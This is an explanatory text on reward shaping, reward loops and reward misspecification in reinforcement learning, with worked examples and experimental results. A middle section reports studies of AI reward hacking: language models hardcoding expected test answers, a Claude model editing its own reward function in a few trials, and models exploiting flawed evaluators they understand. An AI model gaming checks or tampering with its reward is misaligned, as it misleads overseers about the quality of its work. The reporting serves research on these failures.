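In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as N grows, provided the potentials are bounded. In an episodic task, it is zero because the terminal state has a potential of zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change. Since this holds on every path, it also holds on average over slips and other accidents. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's expected return from s₀ by Φ(s₀), so the policies keep the same order. As Klassen notes, a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it.

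The agent can't gain an advantage by circling. Rolling from square 7 to 8 and back gives a discounted shaping total of 0.02 − 0.9 × 0.17 = −0.133. In general, a lap of k steps that starts and ends at state s gives (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s), and repeating it forever gives −Φ(s), the same total as going to the door.

A single lap can still bring a positive shaping reward. If the designer sets the potential to minus the distance from the door, divided by 10, square 7 has a potential of −0.3 and the same lap gives +0.057. Repeating the lap forever gives 0.3 in total. Going to the door gives the same shaping reward, plus the task reward. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the theorem implies only that looping can't raise the return above what the original task would allow, though it is commonly misread as implying that loops earn no shaping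 reward.

### Why endings need a potential of zero

If terminal states had other potentials, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) would depend on where and when the episode ended. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits next to a state whose potential is zero. One exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first exit gives 1,000γ and the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

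The error comes from stopping the sum too early. A terminal state leads only to itself, so if its potential is K, each further step there would give a shaping reward of (γ − 1)K, and the discounted sum of these rewards would be −K. But the episode ends before the agent receives any of them. Setting the terminal potential to zero includes their total in the reward for the last move.

Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward for the last move. This fails because the sum then ends one step sooner, at γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁), so the potentials of the states just before the exits can distort the choice in the same way.

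Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. That is right if the limit is part of the task. If the limit only restarts training and the algorithm bootstraps from the last state, that state should keep its potential, because its estimated value under shaping is already lower by Φ(s) and the two cancel.

The earlier remedy for a constant added to every reward is the special case of this theorem in which every non-terminal state has the potential −c/(1 − γ). Each ordinary step then earns a shaping reward of c, and the last step earns c/(1 − γ). In the room with a hint of 0.2 per step, the door would be worth 3 instead of 1, and falling down the stairwell would be worth 2 instead of 0. Waiting forever is also worth 2, so the robot gains nothing by lingering.

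### What designers can do with more knowledge

Shaping rewards that aren't based on a potential can change the best policy. Suppose two routes of equal length lead from A to B, and the shaping rewards on the left route add up to 0.1 more than those on the right. Potential-based shaping can't produce this difference, because its total depends only on the two ends and the number of steps. If the task's own reward is 0.05 higher on the right route, the right route is best without shaping, but the left is best with it. A designer can't be sure the shaping is harmless without ruling out environments like this one.

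A designer who knows the environment can sometimes use other forms of added reward safely. For example, the robot that could collect 4.97 by shuttling next to a door worth 1 would have gone straight through a door worth 10, so the same bonus would have done no harm. Bahrpeyma points out that the theorem does not rule out such cases, and researchers have found wider classes of safe rewards under extra assumptions. But partial knowledge of the environment may not help. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that the potential form is still the only safe added reward even when the guarantee has to cover only a much smaller set of possible dynamics.

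### How a potential changes learning

Potentials can speed up learning by giving the agent a better starting point. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One starts with all its Q-values at zero and receives shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards, but its Q-values for each state s start at Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, each update changes their Q-values by the same amount.

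The robot's first move from square 7 to square 8 shows this. With shaping, the table entry for that move starts at 0 and moves towards 0.02. Without shaping, it starts at 0.7 and moves towards 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the gap is 0.02 in both cases. The two agents' tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the agents also behave alike under the usual rules for choosing actions.

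A potential therefore acts as a first guess at the value of each state. If the guess is right, every optimal value under shaping is zero, which makes learning easy. A poor guess can slow learning. Wiewiora warns that starting values below the true ones can lead to the exponential learning times that Koenig and Simmons found with goal-only rewards. The equivalence holds when values are stored in a table, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it for neural networks.

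The potential can change during training. The terms still cancel if each shaping reward uses the potential at the time the agent left one state and the potential at the time it reached the next. When an agent stores experiences and learns from them again, combining an old value for one state with a new value for the other breaks the cancellation. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, recompute both values whenever their learned potential changes.

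They also keep the potential below 0.9 when the goal is worth 1, so that reaching the goal always brings a positive reward. In the room, doubling every potential would break this rule. Going through the door from square 9 would then give 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, while waiting there for one step would lose only 0.18. The door would still be the best choice, because waiting forever would lose 1.8. But an agent that had not yet learned to look that far ahead would get a large penalty for the right move.

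### Sound potentials in a room with lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much such short-term effects matter. Their agents had to cross a 9×9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. In the SimpleCrossing task, a wall with one opening blocks the way. In LavaCrossing, lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The layout changes every episode. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, with a deduction for each step. An episode times out after 324 steps.

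Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained the agents with PPO and γ = 0.99. The agents had no memory and saw only a 7×7 or 5×5 area around them. The researchers ran 160 training runs of three million steps each, with ten random seeds for each combination of task, view and reward. Within each task and view, only the reward differed. They registered their main comparisons before the runs.

Both main potentials are −1 at the start and rise to 0 at the goal. One uses the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and the other uses the length of the shortest open path. The program calculates both from the full map, so the reward carries information that the agent can't see. A "naive" bonus, used as a control, rewards every reduction in straight-line distance to the goal and subtracts nothing for moving away.

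The table gives the success rate averaged over training, from 0 to 1.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight line | Shortest path | Naive bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not tested |
| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not tested |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential raised the success rate of agents with the 7×7 view to 93% by the end of training, compared with 76% without shaping and 61% with the straight-line potential. The improvement over no shaping was only just statistically significant for these agents (p = 0.0499), but much clearer for agents with the 5×5 view (p = 0.007).

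Agents without shaping struggled mainly to find the opening. After the first 100,000 steps or so, most of their failures were timeouts, and in 88% of those timeouts they had not yet crossed the lava. The shortest-path potential leads through the opening, whereas the straight line often leads into the lava. On SimpleCrossing, agents without shaping already did well, so a potential had little to improve. With the 5×5 view, the straight-line potential made learning significantly slower.

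#### Early deaths

Shaping also led more agents into the lava early in training. The next table gives the share of LavaCrossing episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| View | No shaping | Shortest path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 22.5% | 28.9% | 53.3% |
| 5×5 | 18.7% | 43.0% | 58.2% |

Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted this from the rule that terminal states must have zero potential. Lava is a terminal state, so its potential is zero, while every square before it has negative potential. Stepping into the lava from state s therefore gives a shaping reward of −Φ(s), which is positive. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives about 0.5 for a step into lava and at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal.

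Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal. Dying only makes the rest of that total arrive sooner. Only reaching the goal also earns the task reward, so entering the lava is never the best choice. But an untrained agent has not yet learned to expect the later rewards, so the immediate 0.5 can outweigh them and lead it into the lava. On a physical robot, each of these deaths early in training would be an accident.

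Lowering the potential of the squares beside the lava didn't help. With the 7×7 view, 56.3% of early episodes still ended in lava. The change raises the reward for stepping into the lava, because the lava's own potential stays at zero. It also discourages the agent from using the opening, which is in the same line as the lava.

#### Loops with and without a sound potential

None of the 20 runs with the naive bonus learned either task. The agents went round in loops until time ran out, as the earlier formula for reward loops would predict. Moving back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including the turns, and gains up to 0.118 per lap. Repeating this forever is worth 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0. The agents collected 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses per timed-out episode, more than the 6.4 that 54 laps between two squares would have brought. Longer laps, with fewer turns per step,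 would explain the difference. Only 7.7% of early LavaCrossing episodes with this bonus ended in lava, the lowest rate of any reward, even though the agents never learned to reach the goal.

The result from SimpleCrossing with the 5×5 view is harder to explain. Three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential also looped and never learned, although the other seven reached success rates of 94% to 100%. Every run without shaping learned.

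One suspect was a small reward for standing still. The shaping reward for an ordinary step splits into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

The bracket measures progress. The other part is positive whenever the potential is negative, so an agent that turns on the spot at its starting distance from the goal gets 0.01 per step. Without discounting, this part adds up to 3.24 over 324 steps, compared with about 0.1 over a successful episode of 20 steps.

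To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turns the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, and looping was no less common. The change also gave the last step into the goal a shaping reward of about −0.9, nearly cancelling the reward for arriving. Half the runs still succeeded less than 5% of the time after 500,000 training steps.

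The cause of these loops is unknown. One possible cause is the *critic*, the part of PPO that estimates how much reward will follow. With shaping, the critic has to learn each state's value minus its potential. The potential depends on the agent's position on the map, but two distant positions can look identical in a 5×5 view. Another possible cause is the program's automatic rescaling of rewards. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested neither explanation, and they chose the experiment with the shifted potential only after seeing the loops.

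The experiments also gave no evidence that shaping helps more when the agent sees less. All these results come from two small tasks and one set of PPO settings, so other settings might avoid the loops or the early deaths.

### Telling a wrong reward from a failing learner

The agents with the naive bonus and the failed agents with the shortest-path potential behaved similarly, but they need different fixes. A designer can tell the two cases apart by comparing the discounted return of the agent's behavior with that of the intended behavior.

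With the naive bonus, the agents earned about 0.034 per step. Continued forever at γ = 0.99, that gives a discounted return of 3.4, while going directly to the goal gives less than 2. Looping earns more, so the reward is wrong, and a better learning algorithm would only find the loops more reliably.

With the shortest-path potential, the discounted shaping rewards for looping until the time limit add up to at most 1. Reaching the goal in 20 steps gives the full 1 plus about 0.78 for the task itself. Since the reward correctly favors reaching the goal, looping is a failure of learning. Better exploration, a wider view for the agent or different training settings might help.

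Timeouts and successful episodes have to be compared by their discounted return. In the failed runs, the undiscounted total was 2.51 to 2.77 for a timeout and 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal, so an engineer who looked only at those totals would wrongly conclude that the reward favoured looping.

The boat in CoastRunners scored more by circling than it could have by finishing, so its reward was wrong. In other earlier cases, the agents seem not to have learned the behavior their reward favored. The simulated bicycle probably circled even though riding to the goal would have earned more, and some Road Runner agents kept dying even when the penalty exceeded anything they could earn.

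A sound potential keeps the designer's hints from changing which policy is best under the task reward, but it does not correct a flawed task reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a substitute reward "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return of the true reward. Potential-based shaping meets this standard when the task reward is the true one, because the two returns rise and fall together. If the boat's score is the task reward, though, the best shaped policy is still to circle in the lagoon. Skalse and colleagues also show that a substitute is usually hackable if it leaves out some of the things designers care about or ignores fine distinctions between outcomes.

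### Optimal policies and trained networks

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner objects more broadly to reasoning from optimal policies. His objection concerns methods such as PPO, in which a reward adjusts the network to make certain actions more likely in certain situations. This doesn't require the network to represent the reward or aim for it.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever leads the robot to notice trash, pick it up and carry it to the can. The robot may later work out that the button causes the rewards. But training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to seize the button.

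The mathematical guarantees that a learner will reach an optimal policy also depend on conditions that real training doesn't meet, such as trying every action at least once. Turner points out that a robot that did this would soon destroy itself. A network may therefore never find the behaviour that earns the most reward.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training maze, an agent that heads for red objects gets as much reward as one that seeks reward. Evolution likewise selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their aim.

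The MiniGrid results support part of this objection. The straight-line and shortest-path potentials have the same optimal policies, but agents with the 7×7 view averaged 0.45 success on LavaCrossing using one and 0.84 using the other. Turner cites reward shaping as the most prominent counterexample to the idea that rewards express what a designer ultimately prefers.

But the objection weakens claims about motives more than predictions about behaviour. PPO still adjusts the network towards actions that earn more, whether or not the network represents reward. Training can make the boat circle without making it want points, and all 20 runs with the naive bonus failed as the calculation predicted. The objection makes a practical difference outside training, where a robot that learned to linger near a door because of a bonus might keep doing so in a building where it gets no bonus.

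In a later post, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner distinguishes earning reward through unintended solutions from seeking the reward signal for its own sake. People call both reward hacking. Language models often do the first, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program. As evidence, the post cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on tasks that were progressively easier to exploit. The model edited its own reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

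*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, is more cautious about the result. It agrees that the rate was below 1%, but notes that neither retraining the model against exploits nor training it to be harmless removed the behaviour. It also expresses doubt that ordinary training would resemble this artificial series of tasks. Turner now thinks models are more likely to seek reward directly than the 2022 essay suggested. A language model has already learned what "reward" means before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start.

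### Whether abler agents exploit flawed rewards more

If a reward is wrong, a more capable agent can produce a worse result. Pan and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built four environments with flawed rewards and varied the size of the agent's network, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of its training. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases, agents past a certain level of ability switched abruptly to a different kind of behaviour, and the true reward fell sharply.

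*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related language models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tasks. R1-Zero, which was trained more heavily with reinforcement learning, exploited flaws in the evaluation substantially more often. Anthropic, in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance.

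Knowing how the evaluation works seems to play a part in whether models exploit it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured whether models could predict what a flawed evaluator would accept and explain how to exploit it. In one of its environments, models began to visibly exploit the evaluator only once they showed this knowledge. Instruction-tuned models scored higher on it than their base versions (0.82 against 0.65 for Llama 3), although safety training could partly keep them from acting on it. A model can have this knowledge without valuing reward for its own sake, so the finding is compatible with Turner's view.

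*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in long programming tasks. It compares each model's score on tests the model can see with its score on hidden tests of the same requirements. Strong and weak models both scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but stronger models scored higher on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores was therefore smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest had one.

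These findings need not conflict, because a more capable agent is usually better both at exploiting a reward and at doing the intended task. In *SpecBench*, a well-built program passes the visible tests as easily as a brittle one, so a model that can write one loses no reward by doing so. In the boat race, however, circling earns more than finishing the course, so a more capable agent would circle better.

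## Rewards learned from demonstrations, from people and from video

In the examples so far, a designer or a language model wrote the reward as a formula. For many tasks nobody can write a good formula, but someone can demonstrate the task, praise the agent while it practises, or film someone doing it. A program can turn any of these into a reward for every step. A learned reward can give the agent the same incentives to linger or quit as a written one, but the incentives are harder to notice because no line of code contains a survival bonus or a penalty for each step.

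### Imitating an expert with a classifier

In *adversarial imitation learning*, an agent learns from recordings of an expert and gets no reward from the task itself. A classifier estimates the probability D that a single step, made up of a state and an action, came from the expert. The higher D is, the more reward the agent gets for that step. The classifier keeps retraining on the agent's latest behaviour. If the agent comes to match the expert, the classifier cannot tell their steps apart, and D is 0.5 at every step.

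The designer still has to choose a formula that turns D into a reward. Three are common:

| Formula | D = 0.01 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| log D | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 |

All three give more reward for expert-like steps. But the first is always positive, so it also rewards the agent for surviving, and the second is always negative, so it also penalizes every step. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traces both biases to the usual convention that everything after the end of an episode has zero reward.

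They showed how strong the first bias can be on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. They replaced the classifier with one that always gave 0.5, so the agent earned 0.69 per step whatever it did. Without any expert data, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score, which was better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on Hopper with this formula may therefore be due in large part to the reward being positive.

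With log D as the reward, the same robot can get a higher return by falling over than by imitating the expert. If γ = 0.99 and it imitates the expert perfectly forever, its return is −0.69/0.01, or about −69. If it falls over after five clumsy steps with D = 0.01, its return is about −23.

The third formula can give rewards of either sign, but Kostrikov and colleagues warn that they are mostly negative at first, because the agent's steps are easy to tell from an expert's and D is low. As a result, agents often learn to end the episode early before they learn to imitate the expert.

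### A detour that beats the expert

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the incentive to stay using an example with two ordinary states, 1 and 2, and a goal. The expert goes from 1 to 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1 and to 2 again before going to the goal.

A fully trained classifier compares how large a share of each one's steps a given move makes up:

| Move | Share of expert's steps | Share of agent's steps | D | −log(1 − D) |
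|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With γ = 0.99, the returns are

expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44.

The agent earns more reward by turning back. The paper gives the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms, but only their ratio matters. Turning back is better whenever the reward for the first move is more than (1 − γ²)/γ, or about 0.02, times the reward for the last. The same threshold applies to the robot that shuttled next to a door, which could also go back without a penalty.

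With these rewards, the expert's route would be better only if γ were below about 0.73. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, work out a similar case in which every expert move earns the same reward and every other move earns nothing. Looping forever just before the goal is then better than finishing whenever γ is above 0.618, and γ is usually set much higher than that.

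Retraining raises the reward for finishing, but too slowly to solve the problem. As the agent finishes less often, finishing becomes a clearer sign of the expert, so its reward rises, but only logarithmically. If the agent makes k detours before it finishes, the reward for finishing is log(k + 2). For finishing to be worth more than another detour at γ = 0.99, that reward must exceed 34.5, which takes about 10¹⁵ detours. Jena and colleagues note that programs also usually cap the reward to keep training stable.

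### A reward for the time after the end

To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues propose also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends. They add a marker to the state that shows whether the episode is over, and the classifier scores this "after" state like any other. The after state earns a high reward when the expert finishes and the agent doesn't, because it then looks typical of the expert. It earns a low reward when the agent falls and the expert keeps going.

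In the three-state example, suppose D is 0.5 for both of the expert's moves and for the after state. The expert's route then earns 0.69 at every step forever, which is worth 69.3. The detour earns the same except on the backward move, which earns nothing, so it is worth 68.6 and the expert's route is now better.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm with three blocks on a table. The arm had to reach a given block as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets provided the demonstrations. With −log(1 − D) and no reward for the after state, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. The full method, which learns a reward for the after state, soon learned to imitate the task.

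Jena and colleagues object that many tasks can end in several ways. A robot might break the glass it was supposed to pick up, and the after state looks the same whether the robot succeeded or failed. In the example above, an agent that took a wrong exit instead of the last step to the goal would lose one reward of 0.69 and still collect nearly all of the 69.3.

They compared the formulas on five small MiniGrid tasks, using 1,000 recorded runs of a trained agent as demonstrations. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends only at the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends the episode, but the agent succeeds only if it opened the red one first. In DistShift, the episode ends at the goal or in lava. The table gives success rates over three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

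| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the after state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the always-positive reward, episodes ran until the time limit. With a fixed penalty and no information from the expert, the agent still solved the Empty task every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalty. With the learned after-state reward, the agent succeeded 26% of the time on GoToDoor, about as often as it would by opening a door at random. That fits the objection, although Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method, which also learned slowly.

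The third formula did best here. It penalises moves the expert wouldn't make, so turning back and taking a wrong exit both lose reward. But Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, found nearly the opposite in six simulated control tasks, most of which involved walking or running. On a scale where 1 is the expert's score, −log(1 − D) scored at least 0.91 in every task. The third formula scored about 0 on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d and 0.32 on BipedalWalker, and log D scored about 0 on all four. Those two formulas did work on HalfCheetah and Reacher.

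The pattern matches the incentive to leave. In the four tasks where these formulas failed, the episode ends when the agent falls, while in HalfCheetah and Reacher the agent can't end it early. Wang and Li suggest that the incentive to stay may be less widespread than people had thought. But their tasks mostly reward an agent for staying upright and moving, so they would be unlikely to reveal an incentive to stay.

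A positive reward isn't enough by itself, either. Another formula they tried, which gives between 1 and 2.72 per step, failed on Ant, perhaps because even steps that look nothing like the expert's earn at least 1. The learning algorithm matters too. On BipedalWalker, the third formula worked very well when they replaced PPO with TD3.

### Praise that adds up to a loop

A person can also teach an agent by watching it and rewarding or punishing each move. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015) studies agents that learn to predict this feedback for every state and action and use the predictions as their reward.

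Human trainers tend to give more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone cite an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 69.8% of all feedback was positive. Of the 18 trainers, 16 gave more rewards than punishments even in the first quarter of training, when the agents were generally at their worst. In two of Knox and Stone's own earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward, including eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear even ten lines a game.

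If the agent adds up this feedback over time, generosity creates reward loops, which Knox and Stone call *positive circuits*.

They first tested this on driving an underpowered car out of a valley, using models of the feedback given by 19 earlier trainers. They trained new agents on each model with discount factors from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents collected more predicted praise as they got worse at driving out. However, the trainers had originally taught agents that considered only the immediate reward, and might have given different feedback to agents that also considered future rewards.

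A second experiment removed this mismatch. Online volunteers taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. They pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1. Each robot used one of five discount factors (γ) during training, which stopped after five visits to the goal or 300 steps. Knox and Stone excluded unusable sessions, leaving 42 trainers. Success fell as γ rose, with a clear difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006).

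Of the 42 trainers, 35 created at least one positive circuit, including half of those who gave mostly negative feedback. Trainers adapted to some extent. All trainers at γ = 0 gave mostly positive feedback, while most at γ = 0.99 and above gave mostly negative feedback. One trainer whose robot used γ = 0.9 said that only the punishment key seemed to work.

### How far ahead the agent should look

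The simplest solution is to set γ to 0, so that the agent takes whichever action it expects the trainer to rate highest right now. A loop then has no extra value, because the agent never adds up future praise. Knox and Stone note that all earlier systems of this kind had discounted the future unusually heavily, and their results explain why that worked.

But an agent with γ = 0 learns only which move to make in each square, not that the goal is to reach the water, so the trainer has to teach every move. To keep a high γ without the loops, Knox and Stone made the task continue after success. A robot that reached the water went straight back to the start and could earn more praise, so finishing no longer cut off its rewards. As in the fix for imitation learning, the end of the task now has a nonzero value.

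With 107 trainers, success was about equally high at every discount factor below 1. Knox and Stone then tested the successfully trained robots in situations they hadn't been trained for:

- **Starting off the route.** Of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten squares away from the best path. Robots with lower discount factors did so less often.
- **A blocked route.** When an obstacle closed the best path, 9 of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 still found the goal. Only one of 14 did at γ = 0.9, and none did at lower values.

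So looking ahead helps the agent learn the goal as well as the moves, provided that success doesn't end its rewards.

This worked in a grid small enough for the program to recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step. In larger tasks, programs usually update mainly the states near the agent. When Knox and Stone tried this, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They think this happened because all values start at zero and most feedback is positive, so places the agent has visited look better than unexplored ones. The agent stays near the start, and the trainer has no chance to praise it near the goal.

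### Praise as a message

Trainers may create reward loops because they use praise to convey information. A parent who gives a child candy for using the toilet may want the child to learn that this was the right thing to do, not that toilets are a source of candy. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) used reward loops to test which lesson people intend.

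Their example is a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a path to the house without stepping in the flowerbeds. Suppose the path has two squares with a flowerbed beside each. The owner gives +1 for every correct move, including leaving a flowerbed, and −1 for entering one. Fido can then make this lap:

| Move | Feedback |
|---|---|
| First path square to second | +1 |
| Second path square into the flowerbed | −1 |
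| Back through the flowerbed | 0 |
| Out onto the first path square | +1 |

Each lap earns a net reward of 1 before discounting. At γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth about 25, while walking into the house earns two rewards worth 1.99 in total. The owner punished the trampling, but a dog that maximises reward should still trample the flowers on every lap.

A learner that treats feedback as a message avoids this problem. In Ho and colleagues' model, the learner starts with several possible target behaviours and updates their probabilities after each response. Suppose the owner praises correct moves 90% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. If the learner starts with even odds that a move is correct, praise raises the probability to 82%, and a second instance raises it to 95%. Praise makes the learner more certain that the move is correct without making it more valuable to repeat.

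People who expect a learner to maximise reward should avoid creating loops, or remove them once the learner starts to circle. Ho and colleagues tested whether people do this in three sets of experiments. In the first, participants gave feedback on individual actions by virtual dogs. In the second, they trained a virtual dog programmed to improve over time. In the third, they taught real learning algorithms, some of which maximised reward while others treated feedback as a message. In all three, people strongly tended to use feedback as a message. Two earlier experiments in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) had suggested the same.

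People also seem to interpret punishment this way. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that when a harmless punishment sends a clear message, people expect it to work as well as a harmful one.

Designers would therefore do better to treat a click of approval as evidence about the move than as a quantity to add up. Asking trainers to praise less would fix some loops, but they would then have to teach in a way that doesn't come naturally.

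### When a vision model rewards the wrong thing

A vision-language model can reward an agent without a person watching every step. It compares video of the agent with a written instruction and gives a higher reward the better they match. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when these rewards are wrong. They used CLIP and X-CLIP, models from 2021 and 2022, so the error rates they measured are weak evidence about current models.

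These models turn the video and the instruction into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" get similar lists because they share most of their words. The score also tends not to depend on whether the agent completed every step or in what order. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine can earn a high score for just picking up the tool.

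Huang and colleagues compared two reward models, Pixl2R and a variant of ELLM, against DEIR, a bonus for novelty, and against no added reward. They used Montezuma's Revenge, a long MiniGrid task and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to take a key and leave the room, but it earned rewards over large parts of the screen, even for falling off cliffs.

| Added reward | Montezuma | MiniGrid | Crafter |
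|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM variant | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

The vision-based rewards never did better than no added reward, and on MiniGrid and Crafter they did clearly worse.

Huang and colleagues built a reward model whose mistakes they could control, to find out which errors do the most harm. One version failed to reward some of the correct subgoals. Another rewarded all of them but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 in some wrong places. The wrongly placed rewards hurt the agent more, because they draw it somewhere useless, while a missing reward leaves it to explore.

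The fix rewards the agent only once per instruction, and only when the match exceeds a strict threshold. It also reduces the reward for instructions that seem to be fulfilled too often. On MiniGrid, this raised Pixl2R's score from 12.4 to 37.5, still below the score with the novelty bonus alone. Combining the fix with the novelty bonus gave 57.7 on MiniGrid and 0.267 on Montezuma, better than either alone. On Crafter, the combination scored 11.0, well below the 16.8 without any added reward.

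### Paying a robot for progress

A more accurate vision model can still give a robot the wrong incentive if the reward formula is wrong. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people. The model estimates a robot's progress on a task, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion.

The model compares images from several cameras before and after a movement and estimates the change in progress. It scores a gain as a share of the remaining distance, so going from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as +0.5. It scores a loss as a share of the progress already made, so slipping back from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as −0.25. Scoring changes this way keeps the running total between 0 and 1. To limit accumulated errors, the program averages this total with two other estimates, one measured from the start and one from the goal.

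The obvious reward is the increase in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). It already penalises going backwards, so the bicycle could not have gained from it by circling. But with discounting, the return works out as

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

In effect, the robot earns reward for every step it spends in a state of high progress. Tan and colleagues conclude that the robot may prefer to stop in a safe state where the task is nearly finished.

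This happens only if the last step is risky, since finishing safely would still earn a little more. Suppose a robot holds a peg above a hole at a progress of 0.9. Inserting the peg raises progress to 1, but if the robot drops it, the peg rolls out of reach and progress stays at 0.3. Compared with holding still, trying gains 0.1 with probability p and loses 0.6 otherwise, so the robot should try only if p is above 6/7, or about 86%. An extra reward of 1 for completion lowers this threshold to about 35%, so a robot with a one-in-four chance of success should still hold the peg in the air forever.

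Tan and colleagues instead use progress as a potential Φ, give a shaping reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, and add 1 for completion. At γ = 0.99, a robot waiting at 0.9 loses 0.009 per step, or 0.9 in total after discounting if it waits forever. Dropping the peg also loses 0.9 in total, with 0.603 lost at once and the rest while progress stays at 0.3. Since waiting no longer has an advantage, the robot should try whenever it has any chance of success.

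On three tasks with real robots, the full method succeeded 85.0% of the time, compared with only 41.3% when the reward was raw progress. Robots rewarded for raw progress learned to reach states that were good enough and stop there.

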